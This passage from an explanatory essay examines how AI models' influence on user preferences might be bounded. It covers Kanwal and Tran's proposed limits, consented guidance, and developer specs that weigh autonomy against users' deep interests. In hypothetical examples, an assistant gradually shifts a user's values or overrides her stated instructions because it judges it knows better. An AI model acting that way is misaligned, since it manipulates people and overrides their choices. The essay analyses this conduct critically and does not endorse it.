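Still, relying on an AI can be sensible. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone with GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. They also think a person in an acute crisis needs safety first, and that trying to strengthen her independence then could do harm.

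### Limits on changing what people want

Even an assistant that always asks may gradually change the answers it gets. If it praises exercise every morning for a year, the gym member may come to care more about fitness than she otherwise would. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so designers should limit that influence.

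One of their proposals compares how a person's preferences would develop with the AI and under some baseline, such as having no AI. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time t, the AI has to satisfy two limits:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every time t.

Suppose that without the assistant she would rate the importance of fitness at 6 out of 10, and with it her rating would be 6.5 after one month, 7 after two and 7.5 after three. The distances between the ratings with and without the assistant are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 3. If B, the limit on this total, is 2, the assistant would have to change its behaviour before the third month.

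Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as one on speed, but as written it restricts how far apart the two paths can be, however slowly they separate. The first limit adds up the distances over time, so even a small change will eventually exceed any B if it lasts. If an assistant helped a smoker to stop wanting cigarettes, the change would use up more of B every month it lasted. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is unsuitable when their existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction. For teaching, they suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline.

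They propose other limits. An AI shouldn't worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences. It may correct those errors where the evidence is good, but this permission doesn't cover moral disagreements. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep her options open, for example by suspending a gym membership instead of cancelling it. The person should also approve of the result when she looks back. Her approval wouldn't be enough alone, because someone whom an AI has slowly talked into new values will probably approve of them.

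A stricter rule would allow an AI to act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran discuss a proposal of this kind by Micah Carroll and colleagues, and object that doing nothing always passes the test, so an AI following the rule would probably do nothing most of the time. It might not even be allowed to remind the gym member on Tuesday that she had planned to go, since on Tuesday she would rather not hear it, even though on Monday she would have welcomed the reminder.

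Deferring that much would leave people with mistakes they would like corrected. Probably few of the health club members who kept paying after their last visit would have resented a message about it.

### Guidance that people choose

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to go beyond preventing harm and build AI that actively helps people to flourish. They warn that this risks "morphing into paternalism" if the system pushes everyone towards its hidden assumptions about the good life. To avoid this, they would let users and communities decide what the AI should aim for. One person might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another might choose one that holds her to her long-term goals. *Positive Alignment* calls the second arrangement "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals.

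Consent is harder to interpret when people change their minds. Suppose the gym member signs up in January for an assistant that charges her for missed sessions, then in March tells it to stop. If the assistant stops at once, it can't protect her from weakness of will, but if it refuses, it overrides her.

Requiring a day's notice to cancel would solve much of this. If she has present bias, then on Tuesday evening she still wants to go on Wednesday, so she has no reason to make a cancellation that only takes effect then. If she really prefers the sofa, she will want to be free of the arrangement on Wednesday too, and will have a reason to give notice. The delay would help distinguish the two women at the cost of one unwanted charge, though a woman with present bias might still cancel in a temper.

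Many users will never choose a setting. Developers are then in the position of the cafeteria director, because they have to give the assistant some default behavior.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its models, Askell and Carlsmith try to respect both people's choices and their deeper interests. They want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", but they also say that being helpful is different from "pleasing the user" and should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions".

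The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. In an April 2025 version, OpenAI explained that it made as many default rules as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 revision, in *Model Release Notes* (2026), mentions clearer guidance on handling false premises but no change to the aim of autonomy.

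These principles usually agree. If a woman asks at midnight for a message ending her engagement, an assistant can write it and add that she could wait until morning to send it. The principles conflict when she has told it not to make such suggestions. The assistant then has to obey her or decide that it understands her interests better than she does, and the calculation about the gym membership suggests that it would need to be very sure of that before overriding her.

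Autonomy is itself a value, and not everyone ranks it first. An essay in Lawfare points out that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony ahead of it, and that Anthropic admits its framework is not fully neutral. Suppose a man asks for help deciding whether to take a job abroad and says he will do what his parents think best. An assistant might take this for a lack of confidence and encourage him to decide for himself. If he has thought about it and believes the whole family should make such decisions, the assistant would be replacing his values with its own.
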